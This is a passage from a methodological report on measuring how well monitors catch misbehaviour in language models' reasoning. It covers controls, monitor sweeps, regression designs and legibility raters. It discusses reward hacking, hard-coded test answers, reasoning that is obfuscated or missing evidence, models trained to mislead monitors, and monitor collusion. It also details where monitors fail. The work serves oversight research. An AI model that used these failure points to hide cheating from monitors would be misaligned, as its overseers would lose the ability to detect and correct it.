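If f is 5%, r is 0.55 / 0.70, or about 79%. The split barely changes because the monitor flags only about one of the 21 unreadable cases by chance.

This formula is the Rogan–Gladen correction, published in 1978. Epidemiologists use it to estimate how many people have a disease from the share who test positive, given how often the test misses infected people and how often it flags healthy ones. Here, having readable evidence corresponds to being infected. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends the correction for studies in which one language model grades another's answers.

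### Controls that are too easy

The correction depends heavily on c, and the easiest positive controls to make are the most blatant. An investigator might insert "I will cheat by hard-coding the tests" into transcripts and find that the monitor catches nearly all of them. But the real cases may contain only a casual remark that two inputs are all the program needs to handle. In the table, D stays at 60% and f at 5%, and only the catch rate measured on the controls varies.

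| Catch rate on controls | Estimated readable share | Misses attributed to the monitor | Misses attributed to the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 100% | 40 | 0 |
| 75% | 79% | 20 | 20 |
| 90% | 65% | 6 | 34 |
| 100% | 58% | 0 | 40 |

If the monitor would catch only 60% of the readable cases but catches 90% of the controls, the study attributes 34 misses to illegible text when all 40 are due to the monitor. Controls that are too easy therefore make the model look less legible than it is. Controls that are too hard make it look more legible and can push the estimate above 100%, which indicates a problem with the controls or too small a sample.

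Telling a model to misbehave is a convenient way to produce controls, but they are likely to be easy to detect. The study of implicit influence gave models the same irrelevant detail either as a passing remark or with a user's instruction to act on it and conceal having done so. These instructions tended to show up in the reasoning. With the passing remark, the monitor's detection rate was 41 to 46 points lower in two of the four settings, 11 points lower in the third, and about the same in the fourth. Some of that gap may come from evidence that was missing altogether, so it doesn't directly measure how much easier the explicit cases were to read. Still, a detection rate measured on the explicit cases can't simply be applied to the others.

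The best controls are real cases in which someone has already found the evidence. In the audit described earlier, readers who don't know the monitor's verdict copy out any passage that reveals the behaviour. If the investigator draws the audited cases at random from all true cases, the monitor's flag rate on those with such a passage is a direct estimate of c. Drawing them only from cases the monitor flagged would always give 100%.

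When there are too few of these cases, the investigator can insert similar passages into clean transcripts from the same model and tasks. The inserted passages should resemble the real ones in wording and appear at similar points in transcripts of similar length. They must also fit the surrounding reasoning and the final output, because a monitor might otherwise flag the contradiction instead of the evidence.

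It also helps to grade the passages by how plain they are. Suppose the audit finds that 30% of the readable cases contain an outright admission and 70% contain only indirect evidence, and the monitor catches 95% of controls with admissions and 60% of the indirect ones. The catch rate for this mixture is

c = 0.30 × 95% + 0.70 × 60% = 70.5%

With D at 60% and f at 5%, the estimated readable share is 84%. Using only the controls with admissions would have given 61%. Auditors will also miss some faint evidence, so the estimate applies to readers about as careful as they were.

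### Separate controls for each model

A monitor may read one model's style more easily than another's. Suppose two models both have a readable share of 80% and the monitor makes no false flags. If it catches 75% of the first model's readable cases and 60% of the second's, its detection rates are 60% and 48%. An investigator who measures c only on the first model and uses 75% for both will estimate the second model's readable share at 64%, and could mistake a difference in the monitor's performance for a difference in legibility.

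Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found that this happens with real graders. When Mistral Large graded biology answers, the gap between its detection rate and its false positive rate (c − f) was 0.38 for answers from Qwen 2.5 and only 0.09 for answers from Gemma 3. In one comparison, a correction that used the same error rates for both models ranked the better model as worse, with high confidence.

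Each model in a comparison therefore needs its own positive and clean controls. Two models' catch rates may look similar in a small sample but still differ enough to affect a close comparison.

### Carrying the uncertainty through

The estimate of r is uncertain because D, c and f are all estimates. Suppose the rates in the main example come from 100 real cases, 100 positive controls and 200 clean transcripts. The approximate variance of r is

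Var(r) = [D(1 − D)/n + r² × c(1 − c)/m₁ + (1 − r)² × f(1 − f)/m₀] / (c − f)²

where n is the number of real cases, m₁ the number of positive controls and m₀ the number of clean ones. With the small-sample adjustments that Lee and colleagues recommend, the 95% interval for the readable share runs from about 63% to 96%. The text may have been unreadable in 4 cases out of 100 or in 37, so the even split of the misses is only a central estimate.

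The positive controls contribute about 100 times as much to this variance as the clean ones, so any extra effort on controls should go into positive ones. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with a small pilot of each kind, then dividing the remaining controls between the two kinds according to the pilot's error rates. Even 1,000 positive controls would narrow the interval only to about 64% to 92%, because D would still be uncertain with only 100 real cases.

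The formula treats all cases as independent, so a bootstrap is safer if several runs share a problem. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used one to correct a model's judgements of whether pairs of review comments were similar. In each of 10,000 rounds, the researchers resampled whole papers and drew new error rates based on their calibration results, in which the model had correctly judged 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. A monitoring study can resample problems in the same way, then recalculate all three rates and r. Neither the formula nor the bootstrap allows for controls that are too easy, so the investigator should also report r for several plausible values of c.

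The correction becomes unreliable when c − f is small. DeepSeek-V4-Flash caught 97% of the flawed physics solutions but also flagged 92% of the clean ones, so c − f was about 5 points. With a gap that small, an error of 2 points in D changes the estimate of r by about 40 points.

Intervals can also be too narrow when a proportion is close to 0% or 100%. *Estimating SARS-CoV-2 Seroprevalence* (2021) simulated surveys in which 1% of people had antibodies and the test came back negative for 99% of those without them. The nominal 95% intervals contained the true figure in only 90% or 91% of simulations. The same could happen with a readable share near either limit.

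If the monitor flags nothing, the correction can't give a useful estimate of the failure rate. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of automated checks on customer-service agents, had one such batch, and the researchers concluded that they couldn't infer the number of failures from a rate near zero. They also note that the rates in the formula must describe the same unit. If c is the share of transcripts caught, D must also be a share of transcripts, rather than of individual steps or messages.

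### Negative controls

A monitor that flags keywords can score very well on positive controls, especially blatant ones. Negative controls are transcripts in which the behaviour is known not to have occurred, and the most useful ones contain words that might trigger a false positive. *Beyond Content Safety* (2026) tested monitors on the same 193 error-free reasoning chains and found false positive rates from 1% to 84%. Even a monitor that does well on ordinary clean text may wrongly flag text that only discusses cheating.

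Invented examples for a coding task show how to test for this:

| | Alarming words | Neutral words |
|---|---|---|
| The model cheats | "I'll hack the tests by returning 4 and 9" | "I'll return 4 for the first input and 9 for the second" |
| The model is honest | "Returning fixed values would be a hack, so I'll write the general version" | "I'll write the general version" |

A monitor that understands the reasoning flags the top row. One that reacts to keywords flags the left-hand column.

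Pramod and colleagues made harder negative controls by copying each of their harmful conversations up to a certain point and then having the agent refuse to continue. The monitors asked about the agent's actions used thresholds that flagged at most 10% of ordinary clean conversations. When the agent refused at the first harmful step, these monitors still flagged 28% to 48% of the copies with most of the models tested. A company looking for malicious users might want those alerts, but they are false positives if the question is whether the agent did something harmful.

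False flags of this kind can make a model look more legible than it is. Suppose a model writes that hard-coding would be a hack, promises to avoid it, and then does it anyway. The text contains alarming words but no evidence that the model cheated. If the monitor flags 40% of such cases, the relevant value of f is 40%, whatever the monitor's false positive rate on ordinary clean transcripts. With D still at 60% and c at 75%, the estimated readable share falls from 79% to 57%. The investigator should therefore estimate f on honest transcripts that resemble the unreadable cases in wording and subject. The investigator should also replace the alarming words in the positive controls with neutral ones and check that the monitor still catches them.

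## Testing several models against several monitors

Besides using positive controls, an investigator can run a different monitor on the same transcripts. Any new evidence that a stronger monitor finds was already in the text, as is true of evidence found with a better prompt.

### Capability sweeps

In a capability sweep, monitors of increasing strength score the same transcripts from one model. If the detection rate at a fixed false positive rate keeps rising with each stronger monitor, at least some of the misses were due to weak monitors. If the rate levels off well below 100%, something other than monitor strength may be limiting it.

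In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) tested monitors with 7, 14 and 72 billion parameters on eight models that cheated by exploiting loopholes. Larger monitors did better in every case, but going from 14 billion to 72 billion parameters added little. Stronger cheating models were harder to catch.

One of their loopholes shows how a plateau can arise. In a mathematics task, the grader accepted any negative number as well as the right answer. Some models learned to work through the problem normally and then put a minus sign in front of the final answer. A monitor that reads only the reasoning, however capable, would see almost nothing there to distinguish this from an honest attempt.

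*Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* provides a similar check with its re-scored transcripts from seven models. In the two settings where detection was lowest, the detection rates from five combinations of monitor and prompt ranged from 4% to 23% in one and from 14% to 20% in the other. Counting a case as caught if any of the five flagged it raised the rates only to 27% and 21%.

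The 21% total is surprisingly low. If five monitors each catch at least 14% of cases and their misses are unrelated, together they should catch at least 53% (1 − 0.86⁵). These monitors must have caught mostly the same cases. We would expect this if only about a fifth of the transcripts mention the influence, but monitors that all tend to miss the same kinds of mentions would produce the same pattern.

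### Three models and three monitors

A sweep on one model can't show whether another model's transcripts would give the same curve. To find out, the investigator needs a crossed design, in which every monitor scores the same transcripts from every model. This invented example has three models and three monitors, and each monitor has a 5% false positive rate on every model.

| | Weak monitor | Middle monitor | Strong monitor |
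|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 55% | 78% | 93% |
| Model B | 30% | 35% | 38% |
| Model C | 30% | 62% | 91% |

A study that used only the weak monitor would find models B and C equally hard to monitor, each scoring 25 points below model A. With the strong monitor, C scores within 2 points of A, while B scores 55 points below A.

The rates for model B are about what we would see if it plainly admitted its cheating in 40% of cases and left no evidence in the others. The three monitors would then be catching 75%, 88% and 95% of the cases with admissions. Model C leaves evidence in at least 90% of cases, but much of it takes a capable reader to find. A better monitor would therefore catch most of the cheating that is now missed in model C, but very little of what is missed in model B.

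Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, used a large crossed design. They collected 84,396 reasoning traces from 12 open models, gave parts of the traces to weaker models acting as readers, and recorded how often the readers finished the problem correctly. The choice of reader made little difference to how the 12 models ranked. Rankings from the two main readers, Phi-3-Mini and Llama-3.2-1B, correlated at 0.90. Several stronger readers, tested on a subset of the problems, gave rankings that correlated with Phi-3-Mini's at 0.74 to 0.93.

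It is reassuring when models rank the same across monitors, but the gaps between them can still change. In the invented table, the models rank A, C, B with both the middle and strong monitors, but C trails A by 16 points with one and by 2 with the other.

### Choosing the monitors

The monitors should range from the weakest that anyone might use to the strongest available. Three monitors is a reasonable minimum, since two points can't show whether a curve is levelling off. The investigator should measure each monitor's strength on positive controls from the same kind of task, because a model's size or reputation may be a poor guide to how well it reads a particular subject.

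A monitor that is too weak for the subject can't be used to compare models. Roytburg and colleagues also asked three small monitors to judge whether reasoning traces were correct, and the monitors performed close to chance on graduate-level science questions. At a 5% false positive rate, a monitor that is guessing catches 5% of the cases from every model, so all the models look equally opaque.

The monitors should also come from several families, and at least two of those families should include both weaker and stronger monitors. If the weak monitors are all Llama models and the strong ones are all GPT models, the sweep can't separate the effect of capability from the effect of family.

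Every monitor should receive the same description of the behaviour, the same context and a comparable reasoning budget. An identical prompt isn't always fair, because a prompt tuned on one monitor may not suit another. It is fairer to try the same set of prompts on every monitor, using separate tuning transcripts, and keep the one that works best for each. If the investigator spends much more time on prompts for the strong monitor than for the weak one, the results will partly reflect that difference in effort.

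Finally, each pair of monitor and model needs its own threshold, set on that model's clean transcripts. Three models and three monitors require nine thresholds but only three sets of clean transcripts. Some evidence suggests that a common threshold would distort a sweep. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, had 33 language models rate social media comments for hate speech. More capable models tended to be more reluctant to call a comment hateful (reluctance had a correlation of 0.52 with a general index of capability). If monitors behave similarly, a strong monitor at a common threshold could miss cases it had understood.

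### Making the transcripts comparable

A crossed design gives every monitor the same transcripts, but transcripts from different models still differ in more than readability. In the study of implicit influence, four of the seven models supplied their full reasoning. The other three were Claude models, whose developer's interface returns only a summary. The comparison is realistic because a monitor would get the same summaries in practice, but it can't show whether missing information was absent from Claude's reasoning or left out of the summary. Roytburg and colleagues excluded models that supply only summaries.

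The models may also misbehave on different tasks or in different ways. If one model cheats mostly on short programs and another mostly on long ones, a difference in their detection rates may come from the length of the programs. The investigator can repeat the comparison using only tasks on which all the models cheated, or plant similar evidence in each model's transcripts.

Roytburg and colleagues tried something like the second approach in their monitoring test. A larger model inserted a wrong answer partway through each trace and carried it through to the conclusion with as few edits as possible. They compared results on these inserted errors with results on natural errors from problems that most of the models had failed. On mathematics, Kimi-K2's F1 score fell from 0.934 with inserted errors to 0.804 with natural ones, and GPT-OSS-120B's fell from 0.832 to 0.470.

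The F1 gap between the two models was 0.10 with one kind of error and 0.33 with the other. The difference between these gaps could come partly from F1, which depends on how common errors are, and partly from the difficulty of the problems behind the natural errors. Inserted errors allow a fairer comparison between models, but natural errors are closer to what a monitor would have to catch.

### Separating the effects

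A logistic regression can estimate how much of the variation in detection comes from the models, the monitors and particular combinations of the two. It works with log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of detection divided by the chance of a miss. A detection rate of 50% has log-odds of 0, 90% has about 2.2, and 99% has about 4.6. Let p be the probability that monitor j flags transcript k, a true case that model i produced on task t. Then

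ln[p / (1 − p)] = μ + αᵢ + βⱼ + γᵢⱼ + uₜ + wₖ

where μ is a baseline, αᵢ the model effect, βⱼ the monitor effect and γᵢⱼ the interaction between them. The last two terms are random effects for tasks and transcripts. They allow for the fact that some tasks produce more obvious cheating than others, and that several monitors may all find the same transcript easy or hard. Without them, the analysis would treat three verdicts on one transcript as three independent pieces of evidence.

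Log-odds are useful because percentages understate differences near 100%. Raising a detection rate from 50% to 55% eliminates a tenth of the misses, while raising it from 93% to 98% eliminates more than two-thirds of them. Both are gains of 5 percentage points, but the log-odds rise by 0.2 in the first case and 1.3 in the second.

In the invented example, take model A and the weak monitor as the baseline. Models B and C both have an effect of −1.05, the strong monitor has an effect of 2.39, and the middle one has an effect of 1.07. If there were no interaction, adding these effects would predict every other rate in the table. The predictions for B and C are identical, because the weak monitor caught the same share of cases from each. (This arithmetic leaves out the random effects.)

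| | Predicted without interaction | Actual rate for B | Actual rate for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle monitor | 55% | 35% | 62% |
| Strong monitor | 82% | 38% | 91% |

Even without an interaction, the strong monitor would have shrunk the gap between models A and C from 25 points to 11, because both rates were approaching 100%. The gap actually shrank to 2 points. The additional 9 points of narrowing come from the interaction, meaning that C benefits more than A from a stronger monitor.

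Model B has a large negative interaction, as we would expect if its text often lacks the evidence. Suppose one model leaves readable evidence in all cases and another in half of them, and each monitor catches the same share of readable cases from both. A monitor that catches 50% of readable cases will have overall detection rates of 50% and 25%, a gap of 1.1 in log-odds. One that catches 95% will have rates of 95% and 47.5%, a gap of 3.0. The difference between these gaps produces an interaction even though neither monitor has particular trouble with the second model's style.

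When a model's effect depends on the monitor, no single effect describes how monitorable the model is. Model C's effect of −1.05 is its gap from model A with the weak monitor, but the effect would be −0.27 with the strong monitor as the baseline. Investigators should report the detection rate for every model-monitor pair, with an interval, as well as the coefficients. They should calculate these rates by averaging the fitted probabilities over tasks and transcripts, because the coefficients describe individual transcripts and look larger than the differences between average rates. In a small study, a pair may have no misses, which makes its estimated log-odds infinite and requires a correction or a Bayesian prior.

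### How many transcripts

The number of true cases a study needs depends on which difference it has to detect. These figures give an 80% chance of detecting each difference in the invented example at the usual 5% significance level.

| Difference | True cases needed per model |
|---|---|
| A and C with the weak monitor (25 points) | about 60 |
| A and C with the strong monitor (2 points) | about 2,900 |
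| B gains less than A from the strong monitor | about 55 |
| C gains more than A from the strong monitor | about 475 |

A few dozen cases are enough to show that B has levelled off, but detecting C's smaller interaction takes hundreds. The last two figures treat the monitors' verdicts as independent. When both monitors read the same transcripts, their verdicts usually overlap, which makes the gain from one to the other easier to measure. If the strong monitor catches everything the weak one does, about 370 cases are enough to detect C's interaction.

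With 200 true cases per model, the 95% interval for the gap between A and C with the strong monitor runs from C being about 3 points better to about 7 points worse. That doesn't prove the 2-point gap is real, but most studies don't need to prove that. The interval is narrow enough to rule out a gap as large as the 25 points measured with the weak monitor.

Repeated runs of the same task add less information than new tasks. If a study runs each task five times and the outcomes of those runs have a correlation of 0.3, it may need up to 2.2 times as many transcripts as it would with one run per task. Adding monitors doesn't make up for a lack of transcripts, because ten monitors reading 50 transcripts produce 500 verdicts on only 50 examples of what the model writes.

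### Lessons from human raters

People who design examinations have a similar problem, because a student's mark depends on the examiner as well as the essay. The many-facet Rasch model, which dates from 1989, separates the two. Sachdeva and Boudol's version, for ratings on a scale, is

log-odds of the higher of two neighbouring ratings = score of the thing rated − difficulty of the question − severity of the rater − threshold for that rating

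When a monitor gives yes-or-no verdicts, it is the rater and the transcript is what it rates. The statistical model places these quantities on one scale, so an investigator can estimate how a transcript would fare with a stricter or more lenient monitor. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) fits a model of this kind to ratings of summaries, separately for human and language-model raters. It then checks how far the estimates differ from the actual ratings and whether the ratings can distinguish between summaries despite measurement error. A monitoring study could use the second check to identify monitors too weak to tell transcripts apart.

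A monitor can flag few true cases because it doesn't flag readily or because it misses the evidence, and its severity combines the two. Setting thresholds so that all monitors have the same false positive rate removes most of the difference in how readily they flag, so the monitor effect βⱼ then mainly reflects how well each monitor separates true cases from the rest.

The basic Rasch model also has no interaction term. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) points out that models of this kind typically assume a rater is equally severe with everyone, which is unrealistic if the rater is biased against some people. Sachdeva and Boudol fitted a version with terms for each combination of rater and survey question. Rasch analysts treat a poor fit as a finding about the raters or the questions. In a monitoring study, a poor fit to the model without interactions suggests that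 the ranking of models, or the size of the gaps between them, depends on which monitor reads the reasoning.

Generalizability theory addresses the same problem by dividing the variation in scores among its sources, then predicting how reliable the scores would be with more raters or more repeated ratings. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) applied it to 2,377 student essays in Portuguese and English. Twelve language models scored the Portuguese essays, and 11 of those models also scored the English ones. Each model scored each of its essays at least three times.

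On the Portuguese essays, the models' severity differed by up to 219 points on a 1,000-point scale, but their scores correlated similarly with human scores, between 0.47 and 0.56. Differences between the models accounted for 16.7% of the total variation, second only to differences between the essays. A study that reported only correlations would have missed the differences in severity, because a correlation doesn't change when one rater marks everything lower by the same amount.

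Calibrating the models against a sample of human scores removed their overall differences in severity but not the disagreements specific to each model. A monitoring study has the same limit. A new threshold can correct a monitor that flags too rarely, but it can't remove an interaction like model C's.

This kind of calculation, applied to the log-odds in the invented table, attributes 44% of the spread to the models, 41% to the monitors and 15% to the interaction. The interaction has the smallest share, but B and C would be indistinguishable without it.

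Two of Sunkavalli's findings also apply to monitors. First, scoring an essay more than once made a model's average more consistent but didn't bring it up to human accuracy. Running a weak monitor ten times will likewise give a steadier score without supplying knowledge the monitor lacks. Second, new model versions shifted the average score by as much as 133 points. A crossed study that runs for several weeks should therefore use fixed versions of its monitors. It can also re-score a small set of transcripts at intervals to check for changes. In Sunkavalli's tests, 20 essays were enough to detect four of five version changes.

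### Monitors from the model's own family

A monitor may be unusually good at reading text from a model in its own family, as in the earlier cipher experiment with GPT-4.1. The two models share some training and tendencies, so the monitor may have part of the advantage that a model has in reading its own text.

A monitor from the same family as the model it checks is not guaranteed to have an advantage. Anwar and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to solve equations while making a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 monitor predict a wrong answer. In some runs, the model's written working contained mistakes that misled the monitor but did not affect the model's answer. A related monitor could also be worse if it colludes with the model it is checking. Davies and Bearman include freedom from collusion among the conditions for effective monitoring.

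Suppose the strong monitor in the invented table comes from model C's family, and a second monitor from an unrelated family is equally strong on positive controls. The second monitor catches 92% of A's cases and 75% of C's, so C is 17 points behind A, compared with 2 points behind with the related monitor. The related monitor's 91% on C still shows that an existing monitor can find the evidence, and it is the relevant figure if the developer plans to use that monitor. But it doesn't show that C's reasoning is as easy to read as A's for monitors in general.

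Investigators should include same-family pairs and report the results with and without them. They can also add a regression term for whether the monitor and the model share a family. To estimate that term, they need several families, and at least some of the models need both related and unrelated monitors of similar strength. In the three-by-three table, they couldn't distinguish a family effect on model C from any other reason the strong monitor reads C well.

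A robustness check with a second monitor can miss this problem. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* describes monitorability as an intrinsic property of the evaluated model, independent of the monitor's capabilities. It supports this by comparing scores from two monitors on five tasks, finding correlations from 0.62 to 0.98. But both monitors are Qwen models, and both evaluated models are built on Qwen models, so the correlations don't establish whether a monitor from another family would agree. Correlation also measures only whether the two monitors' scores rise and fall together, so it would be perfect even if one monitor always gave half the score of the other.

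### What a plateau can mean

If every monitor in a sweep misses about 60% of a model's cases, as the middle and strong monitors do with model B, there are three main explanations.

The labels could be wrong, which would lower even a perfect monitor's detection rate. The investigator should first audit a sample of the cases that every monitor missed, because wrong labels are probably concentrated there.

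The monitors could all miss the same evidence. They may have been trained on similar text, and in most studies they work from the same instructions. If those instructions describe the behaviour badly, every monitor may look for the wrong thing, and the curve will be flat however strong the monitors are. Positive controls help if they resemble the real evidence. If the strong monitor catches 95% of controls with faint, indirect evidence, it probably isn't missing much evidence of that kind. But the monitors could still miss kinds of evidence that nobody thought to plant in the controls.

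If the labels are sound and the monitors do well on realistic controls, the most likely explanation is that the evidence is missing from the text. That conclusion covers only what a monitor can find by reading. Wang and colleagues also cut off each chain of thought at various points, made the model answer immediately, and measured how early it could earn the reward. Models that used a loophole could often earn it almost from the start. In one mathematics test, this method's F1 score was nearly perfect, while the monitor's levelled off at about 0.7. The models' behaviour therefore contained a signal that the monitor had not found in the text.

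A sweep also can't show what a monitor stronger than any available would find. If the strong monitor in the invented example didn't exist, the results would end with C at 62%, 16 points behind A, and some readers would attribute the remaining gap to obfuscation. Curves can stay flat and then rise sharply, for instance when a model writes in a code that only the next generation of monitors can decode. Wang and colleagues' largest monitor was Qwen2.5-72B, which is well behind current models, so the small gain they found from 14 billion to 72 billion parameters doesn't mean that today's best monitors would do only a little better.

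## Measuring and altering legibility with the monitor held fixed

An investigator can also hold the monitor fixed and either score how readable the reasoning text is or change the text and check whether the monitor's verdicts change. Scoring requires fewer resources and no examples of misbehaviour, but changing the text gives more direct evidence about why a particular monitor missed something.

### Scoring legibility and coverage

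Emmons and colleagues, whose triangle examples introduced these terms, score both with the person who wrote the prompt in mind. Coverage is full only if that person can get from the text to the model's answer without adding non-trivial steps.

| Score | Legibility | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Unintelligible, or in a different language from the prompt | None of the necessary steps |
| 1 | Mostly unintelligible, with small readable pieces | Just a few of the steps |
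| 2 | Some parts make sense and others don't | Some steps, with several important ones missing |
| 3 | Mostly clear, with occasional unintelligible phrases | Most of the steps |
| 4 | Entirely clear | All of the steps |

A language model assigns the scores, using a long prompt that contains these scales and worked examples. The rater scores only correct answers to hard questions, for two reasons. A model may not need to write anything down to answer an easy question, so its text could be a justification added afterwards. When a model gets a hard question wrong, its text may be muddled only because the question was too difficult. The rater doesn't deduct points for wrong turns, and it gives full marks for coverage to a model that openly guesses at a multiple-choice question.

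The researchers first tested the rater on a good derivation for a single chemistry problem, which they damaged by hand by replacing explanations with flowery nonsense or deleting more and more steps. They also used these cases to improve the prompt, so the rater's success on them is weak evidence. For a better test, they automatically damaged real chains of thought. Encoding the text, translating it into a fictional language or switching languages every few words cut legibility scores from nearly 100% of the maximum to between 0% and 50%. Removing paragraphs or an important step lowered coverage but often left legibility high. The rater can therefore distinguish illegible reasoning from incomplete reasoning when the damage is severe and of a kind the researchers thought to try.

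They then scored five models on four sets of difficult questions and puzzles (Humanity's Last Exam, GPQA Diamond, ARC AGI and AIME), once with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the rater and once with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash. Scores are percentages of the maximum.

| Model | Legibility (Pro rating) | Legibility (Flash rating) | Coverage (Pro rating) | Coverage (Flash rating) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.8 | 99.7 | 99.4 | 99.5 |
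| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.9 | 99.9 | 97.9 | 98.0 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 99.7 | 99.6 | 96.7 | 96.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.2 | 97.8 | 98.1 | 97.0 |
| Qwen3 235B | 97.3 | 93.6 | 95.3 | 94.0 |

A monitor can still miss evidence when average legibility is this high. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored no chain of thought below 2 for legibility, so Qwen3's average of 97.3% means that roughly 5% to 11% of its traces lost points. A trace can score 3 with a few unintelligible phrases, and those phrases might be the ones a monitor needs. The problems flagged in this test were mostly milder, such as repetitive or convoluted reasoning and DeepSeek-R1's occasional switches to Chinese. The coverage problems look more worrying for monitoring. Some of GPT-OSS's answers never appeared in its reasoning, and Qwen3 sometimes seemed to guess at a crucial step and hide the guess.

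Emmons and colleagues present the scores as a measure of default behaviour. The scores don't show whether a model could evade a monitor on purpose, which requires separate stress tests. A model that is hiding something may write differently from one solving a chemistry problem, and it could add text designed to raise its scores. The researchers also advise against training models on the scores, because a model might learn to score higher without becoming easier to monitor.

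High legibility doesn't guarantee high monitorability. Davies and Bearman report that Google DeepMind described the reasoning of its newest model, Gemini 4 Argon, as legible and informative but harder to monitor than that of past models.

### The rater is also a reader

Using these scores to explain a monitor's misses is circular. The investigator wants to know whether the text was hard to read or the monitor was weak, but the legibility score itself depends on the reading ability of the model that assigns it. A weak rater may fail to follow a difficult proof and call it illegible, while a strong one may give a good score to text that no person could follow. Emmons and colleagues acknowledge this problem for coverage, where the rater's capability implicitly determines which steps a model has to write out.

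Their two sets of scores show that the choice of rater can affect the results. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave all five models lower legibility scores than Gemini 2.5 Pro did. Both raters ranked the models in the same order, but the gap between the most and least legible was 6.3 points with Flash and 2.6 with Pro. We would expect this if Flash, the weaker rater, had more trouble with difficult text, though a rater that was just as capable but stricter could produce the same pattern.

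The opposite error is also plausible. In *Large Language Models Do Not Always Need Readable Language*, Zhu, Peng and colleagues (2026) had models compress long passages into a dense shorthand of symbols, emojis and fragments of several languages. University students and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered multiple-choice questions about ten passages. The students did worse on the shorthand than on the original text, while Gemini's accuracy stayed high.

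A rater that judged legibility by its own understanding would have rated the shorthand legible. Emmons and colleagues reduce this risk by asking the rater whether a typical person could understand the text, and their rater gave lower scores to encoded text that a capable model might decode. The risk is probably greater with text that looks ordinary but skips steps, because a strong reader may fill the gaps without noticing them.

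One partial remedy is to check the rater against human ratings on a sample of the same transcripts, as Davies and Bearman propose. Another is to use raters of different strengths and from different developers, and to test each one on damaged text. Emmons and colleagues used two Gemini raters, so comparing them can't reveal a bias that the whole Gemini family shares.

### Reading tests

Another remedy is to test whether a reader can use the text, instead of asking a rater's opinion of it. Roytburg and colleagues did this by having weaker models finish problems from partial traces. They used only problems that all 12 of their models had solved, and scored each model by the weaker models' average accuracy when its traces were cut off at many different points.

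Long traces might score well because they offer more help, and some traces reveal the answer early. The researchers checked for both. The ranking of the 12 models correlated at 0.73 with a ranking adjusted for length, and at 0.84 on average with one that excluded the parts of traces that contained the correct answer.

GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate of the 12 models but ranked 11th on this test. The Gemini rater had given it 99.7% for legibility and 96.7% for coverage. Both results can be right because the question sets only partly overlap and the readers are very different. The rater's assumed reader was the person who posed the question, while the main readers in the test were models with 1 billion and 3.8 billion parameters. A developer whose monitor is small and cheap should give more weight to the test result.

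A reader in such a test may ignore the trace and solve the problem alone. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, prevent this by withholding the question. They cut each trace at ten points and ask three small models to guess the answer the writer gave, whether or not it was correct. They use the test to compare two ways of training small models on grade-school mathematics. One trains the models to imitate written solutions, and the other uses reinforcement learning that rewards only a correct final answer, regardless of wording.

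Readers found the reinforcement-learning traces from the Llama and Gemma models harder to use, even when the researchers compared versions of similar accuracy. There was almost no difference for Qwen, which could already solve many of the problems and got about two-thirds of its improvement from learning to stop after answering. Sullivan and Koller conclude that language drifts when a model has to learn something new. That is reasonable, but the evidence comes from three small models and one set of problems.

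Copies of each model, trained in the same way from different random seeds, also read one another's traces. For Llama and Gemma, the copies trained by reinforcement learning understood one another's traces less well than the copies trained on written solutions did. Training a monitor on the same tasks as the monitored model may therefore not teach it to read that model's traces.

### Changing the text

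Suppose a monitor catches 40% of the cases it should flag in a model's transcripts. Another model rewrites the transcripts in plain language, and the same monitor now catches 70% at the same false positive rate. If the rewriting added no information, poor readability had kept that monitor from catching about 30% of the cases. A stronger monitor might have caught them in the original wording.

The right alteration depends on what makes the text hard to read. If the model reasons in a language that the monitor reads poorly, the investigator can translate the text into the monitor's best language. But translation can introduce errors. *The Reasoning Lingua Franca*, a 2025 study of multilingual reasoning, gives an example where "he sent two letters to each of them" became "he sent two letters in total", which led to a wrong answer. A similar error could remove or create evidence of cheating,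 so someone who reads both languages should check a sample.

If the reasoning is hard to read because it uses private abbreviations, the investigator can work out their meanings from other transcripts and have a simple program substitute the full words. This is safer than having a model rewrite the text, because the program can't add inferences.

Investigators can also make readable text harder to use. When Shiromani and Richter rewrote agents' reasoning but left their actions unchanged, detection fell sharply in cases that depended on the reasoning. Zhu and colleagues also held the reader fixed, but varied which model wrote the text. A DeepSeek model answered 94% of questions correctly from the original passages, 90% from GPT's shorthand, 79% from its own and 70% from Kimi's. Some of these differences may come from lost content, because the models compressed the passages by different amounts.

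Removing steps in known amounts measures how much detection depends on coverage. Suppose a monitor catches 80% of true cases, each case reveals the cheating in k separate places, and any one of them is enough. If the investigator deletes each step with probability p, all the evidence disappears with probability pᵏ, so the expected detection rate (ignoring false flags) is

D = 80% × (1 − pᵏ)

Deleting half the steps cuts detection to 40% if each case has one revealing passage, but only to 70% if it has three. A steep fall therefore suggests that the monitor relies on isolated remarks, which a small change in the model's style could eliminate. The investigator should also run two separate tests, deleting only the revealing passages in the first and an equal amount of other text in the second. If detection falls in the first but barely changes in the second, a general coverage score is a poor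 guide to what this monitor needs.

### When the rewriter does the monitor's work

A model that rewrites a transcript to make it readable may add its own inferences. Given "two inputs, return 4 and 9, fine", it might write "The model decides to cheat by hard-coding the two test answers." The monitor then catches the cheat because the rewriter has already identified it. Researchers would attribute the gain to readability, when it came from the rewriter acting as a second, more capable monitor.

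The basic control is to rewrite clean transcripts in the same way and check the false positive rate. In this invented example, the threshold stays the same at first, and the last column shows the detection rate after resetting it to a 5% false positive rate. (The calculation assumes normally distributed scores with equal spread.)

| | Detection | False positives | Detection at 5% false positives |
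|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | 40% | 5% | 40% |
| Careful rewriter | 70% | 6% | 67% |
| Suspicious rewriter | 70% | 25% | 33% |

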